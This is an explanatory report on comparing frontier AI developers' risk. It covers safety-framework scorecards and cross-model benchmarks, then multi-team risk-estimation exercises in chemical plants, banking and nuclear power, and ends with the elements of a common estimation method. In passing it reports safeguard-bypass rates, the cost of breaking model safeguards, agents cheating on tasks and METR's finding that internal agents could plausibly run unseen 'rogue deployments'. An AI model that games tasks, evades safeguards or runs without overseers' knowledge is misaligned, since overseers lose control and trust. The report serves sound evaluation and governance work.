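Developers don't yet publish comparable risk estimates, so anyone who wants to compare developers has to use substitutes. Some organisations score the developers' safety documents, and others run the same tests on every developer's models. A better score usually doesn't mean lower risk, at least not directly, which limits how useful the scores are to a regulator deciding whom to inspect first. The scorers acknowledge much of this.

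### Scores for safety frameworks

SaferAI, the group behind the cyberattack models, has scored companies' safety frameworks in the most detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from the proposal by Campos and colleagues. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it organises its decisions, and each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total. A company gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment, and firm wording such as "we will" earns more than "we may consider".

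Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%.

All twelve developers scored poorly on risk tolerance. None expressed it as severity multiplied by probability, the format that Campos and colleagues prefer, and none explained how it had decided what risk to accept. Meta had the highest score, 22%, mainly because it described the outcomes it wanted to prevent. OpenAI said how bad a severe harm would be, but not how likely one would have to be for the company to refuse to go ahead.

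Which developer ranks first depends on how much weight each area gets. Anthropic led because it scored higher on governance (49%, against OpenAI's 35%), while OpenAI scored higher on identifying and analysing risks. If governance counted half as much as each of the other areas, OpenAI would lead by 33% to 32%.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a commitment is present, not whether it is good. A company could score well for having a capability threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model, while a careful company that writes little down would score badly. Companies may also ignore their written commitments. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues still think a low score is informative, because a low-scoring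 framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%. The scores are becoming outdated, since Anthropic has replaced the version of its framework that they assessed and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The index's 37 indicators fall into six domains and include test results, military work and protection for whistleblowers. Each expert decides how much each indicator matters within a domain. The institute averages the experts' grades for each domain, then averages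 the domain grades.

Anthropic received the highest overall score, 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32). The Chinese companies Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) narrowly passed. xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed. OpenAI's letter grade is a C in the results table but a C+ in the text beside it, so the letter grades are not exact.

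| Company | SaferAI score for framework, 2025 | Index grade for framework, 2026 | Index grade overall, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

Meta and Google DeepMind rank in opposite order in the two sets of framework grades, even though the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. Some companies had revised their frameworks between the two assessments, and the institute's reviewers applied their own judgement. SaferAI had marked Google DeepMind down for hedged wording, such as a promise to make updates "if deemed necessary".

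Averaging six domains also means that a company can raise its overall score without making its models any less dangerous. Raising its governance grade from an F to a B, for instance by improving its whistleblowing policy, could add half a point, which is more than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

The institute wants safety frameworks to use numeric thresholds, but found that they rarely do. This leaves the public unsure what evidence would make a company strengthen its safeguards. The institute advises Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones", and asks OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for measurable ones. It also wants OpenAI to commit to telling the authorities when it crosses a threshold.

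The Future of Life Institute is cautious about whether a better grade means lower risk. It can't verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also can't easily tell a company with poor safety from one that discloses little, and only five of the nine companies answered its survey. Its indicators include answering the survey and endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it can be controlled. A company could therefore lose marks partly for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

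### The same tests for every model

Testers don't have to rely on what a company has written, and they can also test companies that have published no safety framework, such as DeepSeek.

Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, runs the same benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) on models from 15 developers. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. For each danger, it publishes a capability score, a safety score and a risk index. In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the highest risk index of any model had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The indexes for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had stayed low throughout, while the loss of control index for xAI's Grok had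 risen sharply. Concordia launched a second version of the platform on 19 July 2026, and its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

The risk index is not a risk estimate, because it doesn't give the probability of any event over any period. A 50% rise in the index for loss of control doesn't mean that losing control became 50% more likely. The scores also depend on which benchmarks the testers choose. For example, 40% of the models refused more than four-fifths of the requests in one set of dangerous scientific questions, but only 15% did in another set, about biology. Concordia calls honesty a proxy and early warning for loss of control, since a dishonest model might misstate its abilities or intentions. That is a reason to expect risk to fall as honesty rises, but it doesn't show by how much.

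Some companies also pay the testers who compare them. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Under the stated terms, Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. These terms protect the report from interference by DeepSeek, but they do less to counter the influence of a tester's wish to be hired again. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought payment by developers limited the independence of outside testing at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

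A newer set of common tests, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, contains 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The testers keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them, which also means outsiders can't rerun the tests. One benchmark measures the chance that a single attempt will get past a model's safeguards and obtain help with chemical weapons. The result was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026.

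These are real probabilities of a defined event, which is a safeguard failing rather than someone dying. Suppose people make 5,000 such attempts a year on the model with the 1.4% rate and 1,000 on the model with the 5.7% rate. The first model's safeguards would fail about 70 times and the second's 57 times, so the model with the lower rate would have more failures.

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported large differences in how the models in the tracker behave as agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, did worst. A year earlier, Concordia had found open-weight and closed models broadly similar in safety except on biology. Both findings may be right, since the two organisations tested different models on different tasks, but a citizen who saw only the first would think worse of open models than one who saw only the second.

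For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four developers' models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker would have to spend to get past their safeguards reliably. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but those on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 each cost less than $300 to break. This is a useful measure of one company's safeguards, but the public's risk may depend more on the cheapest model to break, because an attacker who fails to get past Claude's safeguards can try Grok.

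METR has had more access to the companies than any of these testers. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR says it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. It concluded that the companies' internal AI agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. This conclusion is much closer to a judgement about risk than a benchmark score is, but it covers the companies as a group and doesn't rank them.

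### Different catastrophes

If these companies all published risk estimates, the figures would describe different events. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, added in May 2026, covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* uses a much higher threshold of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophe differently.

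Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no general figure for how much harm counts as catastrophic. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It gives a scale, that of COVID-19, only for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic covers legal definitions, such as California's, in separate documents.

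xAI's framework of August 2025 sets the line at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. According to Stelling and colleagues, it has no equivalent for loss of control, and the version of Google DeepMind's framework that they assessed refers to "severe harm" without defining it.

An AI-assisted attack that killed 70 people and did little other damage would therefore count under OpenAI's newer document, but not under its older one or under xAI's or Anthropic's. Suppose three developers have identical models, and each model has a yearly chance of 1 in 100 of contributing to more than 50 deaths, 1 in 1,000 of contributing to thousands, and 1 in 100,000 of destabilising the world. Each developer could honestly publish a different figure, and the one that published the last would look a thousand times safer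 than the one that published the first.

METR found similar variety across the industry in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which lists the dangers that each of twelve frameworks covers. Meta's framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, though Meta has since added provisions on loss of control. Google DeepMind's also covered manipulation and misalignment. Cohere's concentrated on more immediate problems such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination.

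Nine of the twelve developers set capability thresholds, but similar thresholds may use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. The EU's code of practice allows this variety. As quoted by METR, it requires measurable risk tiers defined by what a model can do, and lets developers choose whether to add risk estimates.

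### What a risk estimate would add

Some developers say they already have the missing information. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. However, its framework only describes what models in each tier can do and does not state what probability of harm the company would accept. Anthropic says its risk reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", although it gives its overall ratings in words.

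A regulator can do a good deal without these estimates or any agreement on the probability of a pandemic. Tests that are the same for every developer already show whose safeguards are easier to get past and whether a new release is worse than the last one. They can also support a minimum standard. The one FAR.AI published with its leaderboard consists entirely of defences that some developers already use, so a company would struggle to argue that it can't be met.

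Tests are less useful for comparing two models when each does better on a different danger. Suppose model A complies with 2% of requests for help with weapons, and its agents cheat in 12% of their tasks. For model B the figures are 6% and 8%. To say which is more dangerous, someone has to convert both results into the same unit, such as expected deaths a year. If analysts estimated 2 deaths for A and 6 for B from the weapons results, and 30 and 20 from the cheating results, the totals would be 32 for A and 26 for B, making B safer overall despite its weaker safeguards against weapons requests.

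The conversion from cheating to deaths would be mostly guesswork, and the ranking depends on it. If cheating were only a third as dangerous as the analysts thought, the totals would be 12 for A and about 13 for B, and A would rank as safer. But if the regulator's limit were 10 expected deaths a year, both models would exceed it on either assumption, which the test scores alone could not have shown.

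## What happens when several teams estimate the same risk

If two developers publish different risk figures, the gap may come from their systems or from their methods. American reactor estimates raised the same problem, because both the plants and the analysts differed. One way to separate the two is to have several teams assess the same risk, so that any gap between their results comes from the teams and their methods. Chemical safety engineers, bank regulators and nuclear researchers have all run experiments of this kind.

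### One ammonia store, seven teams

Between 1988 and 1990, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated an early exercise in which eleven teams estimated the risks of the same chemical plant. Amendola, Contini and Ziomas published the results in 1992. According to CORDIS, the Commission's research database, a Dutch ministry was to run one of the software packages independently so that the organisers could tell differences between teams from differences between methods. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) recall in *ASSURANCE* that the results differed very widely and that the reasons could not be traced in enough detail from the exercise.

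The Commission therefore helped pay for a second exercise, called ASSURANCE, which ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams, including consultants, research institutes and Britain's safety regulator, studied a real ammonia store. It had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, pipelines, and terminals for ships and trucks. All the teams received the same documents, visited the site once and saw the answers to one another's questions.

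*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared six teams' estimates of how often each of eleven possible accidents would happen. For a break at the arm that unloads ships, the estimates ranged from 4 to 5,800 in a million per year.

Many of the differences between the teams' estimates had mundane causes. When estimating how often the same 10-inch pipe would break, one team counted 10 metres of pipe and others counted 900. Some assumed the pipe was in use 20 hours a year and others that it was always in use. The teams also considered different causes of failure and sometimes took different numbers from the same data source. Lauridsen and colleagues attributed most of the differences to analysts' judgement, national habits and access to data rather than gaps in scientific knowledge.

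The organisers then set common values for the pipe lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated. The table shows the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest for seven of the accidents.

| Accident | Each team's own assumptions | Common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Break in the 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Break in a 20-inch pipe | 100 | 15 |
| Major leak from the feed pipeline | 42 | 26 |
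| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 26 | 33 |
| Break at the ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 615 |
| Break at the truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Across all eleven accidents, the median ratio fell from about 150 to 44. Some of the new agreement came from shared inputs. Three teams gave the same figure for the feed pipeline, 9 in 10 million per year, because they had all multiplied nearly the same generic failure rate by the same length, ten metres, and the same hours of use. If that generic rate was wrong for this pipeline, all three estimates were wrong.

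A more thorough analysis can widen the gap between teams' estimates, as it did for the truck unloading arm. One team divided the accident into four causes, including a truck driving off while still connected. Failure data existed for only one of them, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of the total. Without that team's estimate, the highest figure would have been 40 times the lowest instead of 14,000 times.

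Lauridsen and colleagues write that the gaps between estimates shrank to roughly 10- to 100-fold except for the truck arm, but their summary table shows much larger ratios for the ship arm and the truck's tank. One team's estimate for the truck's tank rose more than 600-fold between the two rounds, although the truck had not changed.

The teams also disagreed about how much harm an accident would do. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that all the ammonia escaped at once. Others assumed the inner steel tank would break but the concrete wall around it would hold, and one team assumed 40% of the roof would fail. For a spill from a ship's tank onto water, estimates of the share of ammonia that would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%. Estimates of the distance at which the cloud could still kill 1% of people ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

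These differences affected the totals. A planner keeping homes out of the area where the yearly risk of death exceeded 1 in 100,000 would have drawn a circle with a radius of about 125 metres using one team's results and 1,310 metres using another's.

Predictions from ammonia cloud models still vary. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 2022) compared about two dozen sets of predictions with measurements from field trials. Within one group of models, some matched the data well, but because of outliers, the highest predicted concentrations were 10 to 100 times the lowest.

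### Thirty-two banks, the same borrowers

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and can absorb losses. The minimum depends on the bank's risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments, each scaled by its risk. Many large banks calculate these weights with their own models. A bank with €10 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 10%. If it switches to models that estimate lower risk and its risk-weighted assets fall to €83 billion, the ratio rises to 12%, though neither the loans nor the capital has changed.

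The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, tested how much such differences matter. In an exercise published in January 2013, 15 banks assessed a hypothetical trading portfolio (Basel Committee, 2013). For a second study that July, 32 large banks supplied their risk estimates for governments, companies and other banks that they had all assessed. The Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) reports that the banks ranked individual borrowers very similarly but differed over how likely each borrower was to default and how much a lender would then lose. For the most extreme banks, these differences could move a 10% capital ratio up to 12% or down to 8%, while most banks fell within a narrower range.

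The Committee also examined data from more than 100 banks to see why their average risk weights varied so much. Most of the variation came from real differences in the risk of the banks' assets. The rest, which the Committee still considered material, came from differences in the practices of banks and their supervisors.

Regulators later limited how far a bank's own models could lower its capital requirement. Under the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, a bank also calculates its risk-weighted assets with standard formulas, and the figure it uses may not fall below 72.5% of the result. In the Committee's example, a bank's chosen methods give 76 and the standard formulas give 140, so the bank must use 101.5, which is 72.5% of 140.

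The Committee says this "output floor" is meant to reduce excessive variation and make capital ratios easier to compare. The floor constrains only low estimates of risk, so a bank with unusually cautious models still reports a lower ratio than its rivals. For a bank at the floor, the published ratio depends on the standard formulas, which may be cruder than the bank's own model, so making ratios easier to compare can make them somewhat less accurate.

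### Thirteen teams and a reactor simulator

The chemical and banking exercises showed that teams disagreed but could not show which were right. Researchers studying human error in nuclear plants could check predictions against what operators did. In the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, published in 2014, 14 crews of licensed reactor operators handled simulated emergencies in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts who had not seen the results estimated how likely the crews were to fail at particular actions. Most teams used different methods.

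For each action, the organisers set aside the highest and lowest estimates. The remaining estimates still differed by a factor of up to about 100 in one type of emergency and slightly more than 10 in the other. No method's estimates were consistently cautious or optimistic. The same method could give some of the highest estimates for certain actions and some of the lowest for others.

Together, the estimates roughly followed the difficulty of the actions, but individual methods often ranked the actions wrongly. Many also underestimated the chance of failure for the hardest ones. One team gave a 2.5% chance of failure for an action that every crew failed. In another case, all 14 crews found and isolated a leaking steam generator in time when their instruments worked, but only seven did without the radiation readings that would have pointed to the leak.

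The simulator was much less useful for judging estimates of rare failures. If none of the 14 crews failed at an action, the true chance of failure could plausibly have been anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 13%, so two estimates could differ a thousandfold and both fit the result.

A follow-up study at an American plant came closer to separating the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst. Nine teams took part, and four of the methods had two teams each. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) found that, for most actions, estimates from teams using the same method were within about a factor of ten of each other. The remaining differences came largely from analysts' decisions about how to apply the method, such as which steps of a procedure to include when estimating how long an action would take.

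That result may look somewhat better than it should, because the analysts had visited the plant and interviewed its staff, and most knew the findings of the earlier study. Only four crews took part, so the simulator data were a weak check on the exact probabilities.

### Is comparison an illusion?

Critics of published risk figures can argue that developers use different methods, and that a difference in method can change a figure by more than a real difference in risk does. On this view, a ranking of developers may mostly reflect their methods rather than the relative safety of their systems.

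Differences in method can greatly change a risk estimate. In the ammonia study, teams assessing the same pipe disagreed by a factor of 20,000. But whether these differences outweigh differences in actual risk depends on how much the risks vary. Most of the variation in banks' risk weights reflected real differences in their holdings, which vary more than their methods do. If one AI developer's systems were a thousand times as dangerous as another's, even rough estimates would probably reveal it.

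The conclusion is also only that a ranking *may* reflect method, but a rough calculation suggests how often it would mislead. If each team's error is a multiplier on the true figure, and the logarithms of these multipliers follow a bell curve, then the logarithms of the highest and lowest of six estimates will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations apart. The median 150-fold range in the ammonia study therefore implies a typical error of about sevenfold, up or down.

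If one developer's systems were five times as dangerous as another's, and both developers made errors of this size, the safer developer would publish the higher risk estimate about 28% of the time. If their errors were only as large as those that remained after the ammonia teams adopted common assumptions, this would still happen about 22% of the time. Ranking developers by their published estimates would be right more often than chance, but a regulator that used the ranking to decide whom to inspect would often pick the wrong company.

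### How large a gap would have to be

The same calculation gives a rough test for any two figures. Estimates from two teams assessing the same accident with their own assumptions would differ by more than about 250-fold only one time in twenty. With shared assumptions, that threshold falls to about 60-fold. The table lists these figures alongside results from the other exercises, which are easier to read because they report the disagreement directly.

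| What the teams assessed | Disagreement about the same thing | Gap that would start to mean something |
|---|---|---|
| Bank capital ratios | Up to a fifth above or below the benchmark | More than 1.5-fold |
| Operator error, same method | About tenfold or less for most actions | Well over tenfold |
| Chemical accidents, common assumptions | 44-fold (median range) | About 60-fold |
| Chemical accidents, own assumptions | 150-fold (median range) | About 250-fold |

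The two thresholds for chemical accidents are better read as minimums than as precise cut-offs, because they come from only five or six teams per accident and the bell curve does not account for extreme outliers such as the truck arm estimate. Even so, they rule out many comparisons. If one developer published a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 and another 1 in 10,000, the tenfold gap would be no larger than two competent teams might produce for the same system. The 28-fold gap between the invented developers A and B's figures for one AI model would also fall short of the threshold.

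A developer's own error bars may not show how much other teams' estimates would differ from its own. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on system reliability in which individual teams' ranges were significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' best estimates. If two developers publish ranges that don't overlap, both may be overconfident.

### Comparisons that hold up better

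Following one developer over time avoids some of these problems. If its method always overstates the risk twentyfold, a rise from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000 still shows that the risk has tripled, because the error cancels out. This works only if the error stays the same. In the simulator study, a method's estimates could be too high for one action and too low for another, so the same method might make a different error on a new model that is dangerous in a new way. Analysts can also change their minds, as the ammonia team did about the truck's tank. A developer that revises its method can keep the comparison meaningful by recalculating the previous year's figure with the new method.

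Rankings are more credible when several methods produce the same order. In the first round of the ammonia study, all six teams that estimated probabilities placed the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely accidents, and four of them ranked a break at the ship unloading arm as the most likely. The seventh team counted how many independent safety barriers would have to fail, without considering how reliable each one was, and placed the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship arm among the least. The six teams were probably closer to the truth, since a weak barrier shouldn't count as much as a strong one, but they used similar methods, so their agreement was not six independent pieces of evidence.

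Even when banks rank borrowers in the same order, the risks they report may not be comparable. Suppose Bank X gives three borrowers default probabilities of 1%, 2% and 4%, and Bank Y gives the same three 0.5%, 1% and 2%. If X lends only to the second borrower and Y only to the third, both report a 2% risk, even though Y's loan is twice as risky according to either bank's model.

AI developers that assess their own systems are in the same position as X and Y. Agreement on ranking helps to compare developers when at least one team assesses all of them, but it does little for a league table in which each company supplies its own figure.

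Comparing parts of an estimate can be more informative than comparing totals if the parts rest on measurements or well-understood science. In the ammonia study, the teams' estimates of how fast ammonia would pour from the broken 20-inch pipe were only 2.3-fold apart, because the physics is well known. For another part, the frequency of a break at the truck arm, the teams had little except judgement to go on. By the same reasoning, two developers' measured rates of safeguard failure might be comparable even when their estimates of expected deaths are not, if the same testers used the same attacks.

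Teams whose estimates differ widely can still agree on whether a risk exceeds a fixed limit. For accidents with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, the ammonia teams' estimates of the number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000. The Dutch limit for existing plants at that frequency was 10, so every team that did the calculation found the plant unacceptable. The organisers had placed an unrealistically large population nearby, which made estimates above the limit more likely. If the limit had been 200, whether the plant passed would have depended on which team did the assessment.

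### Why AI estimates would probably differ more

The ammonia teams had advantages that AI developers lack. They examined the same site, shared their information and could look up failure rates for pipes and tanks in published databases. AI developers assess different systems using private information, and they have few incidents from which to calculate a rate. In the banking study, estimates varied most for governments, and the Basel Committee suggested that banks' estimates may have differed partly because they had few defaults to learn from. Catastrophes caused by AI would be rarer than defaults, so developers would have even fewer cases to learn from.

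Much of the danger from AI also depends on what people decide to do, including attackers who change their plans when a defence improves. The simulator teams struggled to predict trained operators following written procedures. Criminals are less predictable, and researchers can't test a representative sample of them in a simulator. SaferAI's ransomware study gives an early indication of how much estimates can vary. Its human and simulated experts assessed the same scenario with the same procedure, and their estimates of added risk sometimes differed more than tenfold.

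Teams also disagree because they define terms differently. The ammonia teams agreed in advance on a list of accidents but interpreted "catastrophic rupture" in three ways. AI developers have not yet agreed on such a list, and their thresholds for a catastrophe range from about 50 deaths to the destabilisation of the world.

The ammonia teams also had no stake in whether the plant looked safe, but a developer has a stake in whether its own system does. Analysts can reasonably choose between two assumptions at many points in an estimate, and a developer has a motive to prefer the one that gives the lower figure each time. The effects of these small choices compound. If ten inputs are multiplied together and each is 30% too low, the result is about 35 times too low, even though no single input looks unreasonable.

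Developers' figures could still be close together, for instance if companies hired the same consultants or copied one another's risk models. The three identical estimates for the ammonia pipeline show why such agreement would be weak evidence of accuracy. When two developers have each chosen their own assumptions, 250-fold is a reasonable minimum, on present evidence, for taking a gap between their self-assessed totals seriously, and the real threshold is probably higher.

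## What a common method for all developers would contain

The ammonia teams' estimates moved closer together once the teams shared a few inputs, such as the length of a pipe. AI developers would have to agree on more than that before anyone could compare their figures: what counts as harm, which scenarios to model, which baseline to use, how to question experts, how much credit to give safeguards and how to report uncertainty. Nuclear engineers settled similar matters only after decades of practice, and the EU's rules for AI leave most of these choices to each developer.

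### Six things to agree on

Developers would first need a shared definition of harm. Legislators are best placed to write it, because it requires judging which harms matter most. California's law on frontier AI offers a candidate. Jackson and colleagues summarise it as covering risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. People could still dispute how much a model must contribute before the deaths count, and which units to use. Ziosi and colleagues note that economic damage, deaths and violations of rights may have no common measure. Developers could report each in its own unit, but then there would be no single total.

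A common scenario list could start with the four risks that every signatory to the EU's code of practice assesses under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each developer now decides how many scenarios to write for each risk and how detailed they should be. Government security agencies could write a common set, since they know a lot about real attackers. For cyberattacks they could start from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, but Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for the other three risks, and no objective test of when a list is long enough. A developer that modelled extra scenarios could report them separately, so that being thorough didn't raise the total that people compare.

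The baseline needs a fixed date. If every developer subtracts the damage that criminals could do with the tools available on, say, 1 January 2026, the baseline won't rise as rivals release better models. A statistics office or a government AI institute could publish the figures, so that developers couldn't pick whichever crime survey suited them. But databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part in an attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) suggests comparing new models with a reference model instead. Testers can rerun a preserved model years later, so it is a steadier baseline than crime figures, but its test scores don't measure how much damage it enables.

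An elicitation protocol would specify who counts as an expert, what evidence the experts see, whether they confer and how analysts combine their answers. A professional society could write one. The main dispute is over who should answer the questions, because few people understand both current AI and a field such as virology. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop considered using skilled general forecasters or simulated experts instead. It is unclear whether general forecasters can judge how much an AI model helps with a single technical step of an attack, and simulated experts are built from the same kind of system they would assess. A protocol could allow both and still require a minimum number of human specialists for each scenario.

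Organisations that test safeguards, such as government AI institutes, could set the rules for crediting them. A strict rule would give no credit for an untested safeguard and use the cautious end of the uncertainty range for each test result. If 10 of 200 attacks get past a safeguard, the measured failure rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9%, so the developer could claim to block only 91% of such attacks. Developers might object that testers are more skilled than most criminals. Critics might reply that criminals improve, so test results become much less reliable within months.

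Finally, a common method would specify how developers report uncertainty. For instance, each could give low, middle and high estimates of the yearly chance of an incident with more than 50 deaths, more than 1,000 and more than a million. A standards body could settle this format fairly quickly, but agreeing on what the range should include is harder. A range that reflects only the experts' doubts about the inputs will be too narrow if the risk model itself leaves something out.

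### How nuclear engineers did it

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) issued its first standard for probabilistic risk assessment in 2002, 27 years after WASH-1400. The 2002 standard covered only accidents that started inside a plant while the reactor was producing power. The American Nuclear Society published separate standards for external hazards in 2003 and for fires inside the plant in 2007, and the three standards merged into one in 2008, according to ASME's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024).

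The regulator supplies the definitions of harm and the list of hazards. The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020) defines core damage frequency and the frequency of large early releases of radioactive material, and lists groups of hazards to consider, such as internal fires, earthquakes and high winds. A company whose assessment omits some of these hazards has to either deal with them in another way, such as showing with a pessimistic calculation that they hardly matter, or use the results for fewer purposes.

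The standard divides the work into technical elements. For accidents that start inside the plant, there are seven, including listing the mishaps that could begin an accident, estimating how often equipment fails and analysing human error. Under each element, numbered requirements specify what analysts must establish, but not every step of the calculation.

Many requirements have grades, called capability categories. Broadly, Category I allows generic failure data and a coarse model that shows which systems matter most. Category II calls for data from the plant itself and realistic modelling of whatever contributes most to the risk. The committee removed a more demanding Category III in 2022, reasoning that Category II already called for refined analysis where it mattered and that a standard for minimum requirements didn't need to codify more.

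The NRC matches the quality it expects to the decision at hand, so a grade doesn't authorise anything by itself. Its staff generally regard Category II as adequate for most purposes. A company that wants to test a pump less often may need only the parts of its assessment that involve that pump. An assessment can meet Category II on some requirements and only Category I on others, so it may be good enough for one decision but not another.

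Before a company uses its assessment to support a request, qualified peer reviewers compare it with the standard and record its strengths and weaknesses. The NRC's staff can then concentrate on the key assumptions and the reviewers' concerns instead of reviewing the whole assessment in depth. In 2000, when the standard was still a draft, the NRC's advisory committee warned in *Proposed Final ASME Standard for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that staff should not accept an assessment merely because it met the standard, since assessments of widely varying quality could do so.

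Even this mature system has gaps. For new reactor designs, the NRC measures the frequency of large releases instead, but by 2020 its staff had still not defined "large release". They encouraged applicants to look at the definitions in applications the agency had already approved.

### What the EU code asks for

The EU's code is voluntary, but it gives developers of the most advanced models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must model each risk with "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" and build on the scenarios they have written. They must then estimate the probability and severity of harm, also with state-of-the-art methods. The code's glossary defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice" but doesn't name a method that qualifies. Jackson and colleagues say experts have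 not agreed on one.

The code is just as flexible about how a developer expresses its estimate, which may be a word such as "moderate", a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high", or ranges of probability and damage in euros. If one developer reported "moderate" and another reported a 0.2% to 1% chance of €1 billion to €5 billion in damage, both would have used a permitted format, but nobody could tell which risk was larger.

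For each of the four specified risks, signatories' measurable tiers of model ability must include at least one that the model has not reached. They must explain how they use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and they may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. The decision must include a safety margin for errors in the assessment, later gains in the model's abilities and failures of its safeguards.

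The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't specify its size. Suppose two developers each set a limit of 1% a year and estimate their risk at 0.6%. If the first requires its estimate to be below a third of the limit and the second requires its estimate to be below nine-tenths, only the second can release its model. A common method would therefore need a rule for margins as well as for estimates. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' frameworks often don't include a margin.

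### Work by standards bodies, industry and governments

International standards for managing AI risk already exist, including ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, both from 2023. Ziosi and colleagues note that these primarily address narrow AI systems, not general-purpose models. They say inconsistent rules for accepting risk result from poor implementation, and list standards bodies among those who should fix the problem. They attribute the difficulty of building comprehensive risk models to a lack of scientific consensus. This suggests that standards bodies could agree on rules for accepting risk sooner than on how to calculate it.

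According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members' cybersecurity thresholds typically cover the same two abilities: significantly helping people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out a complete attack without human help. But many of the thresholds depend on undefined words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum accepts that this may make developers harder to compare, and says a consensus on what "significant" means may be useful.

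The thresholds also describe different attackers and targets. One of Amazon's refers to a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, who uses AI to find and exploit valuable new vulnerabilities. One of Meta's refers to AI that breaks into a well-protected corporate network on its own. A model could cross either threshold without crossing the other.

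METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template written for an imaginary developer and based mainly on the EU code. It could give companies' documents a common structure, but METR says it does not believe the example is state of the art.

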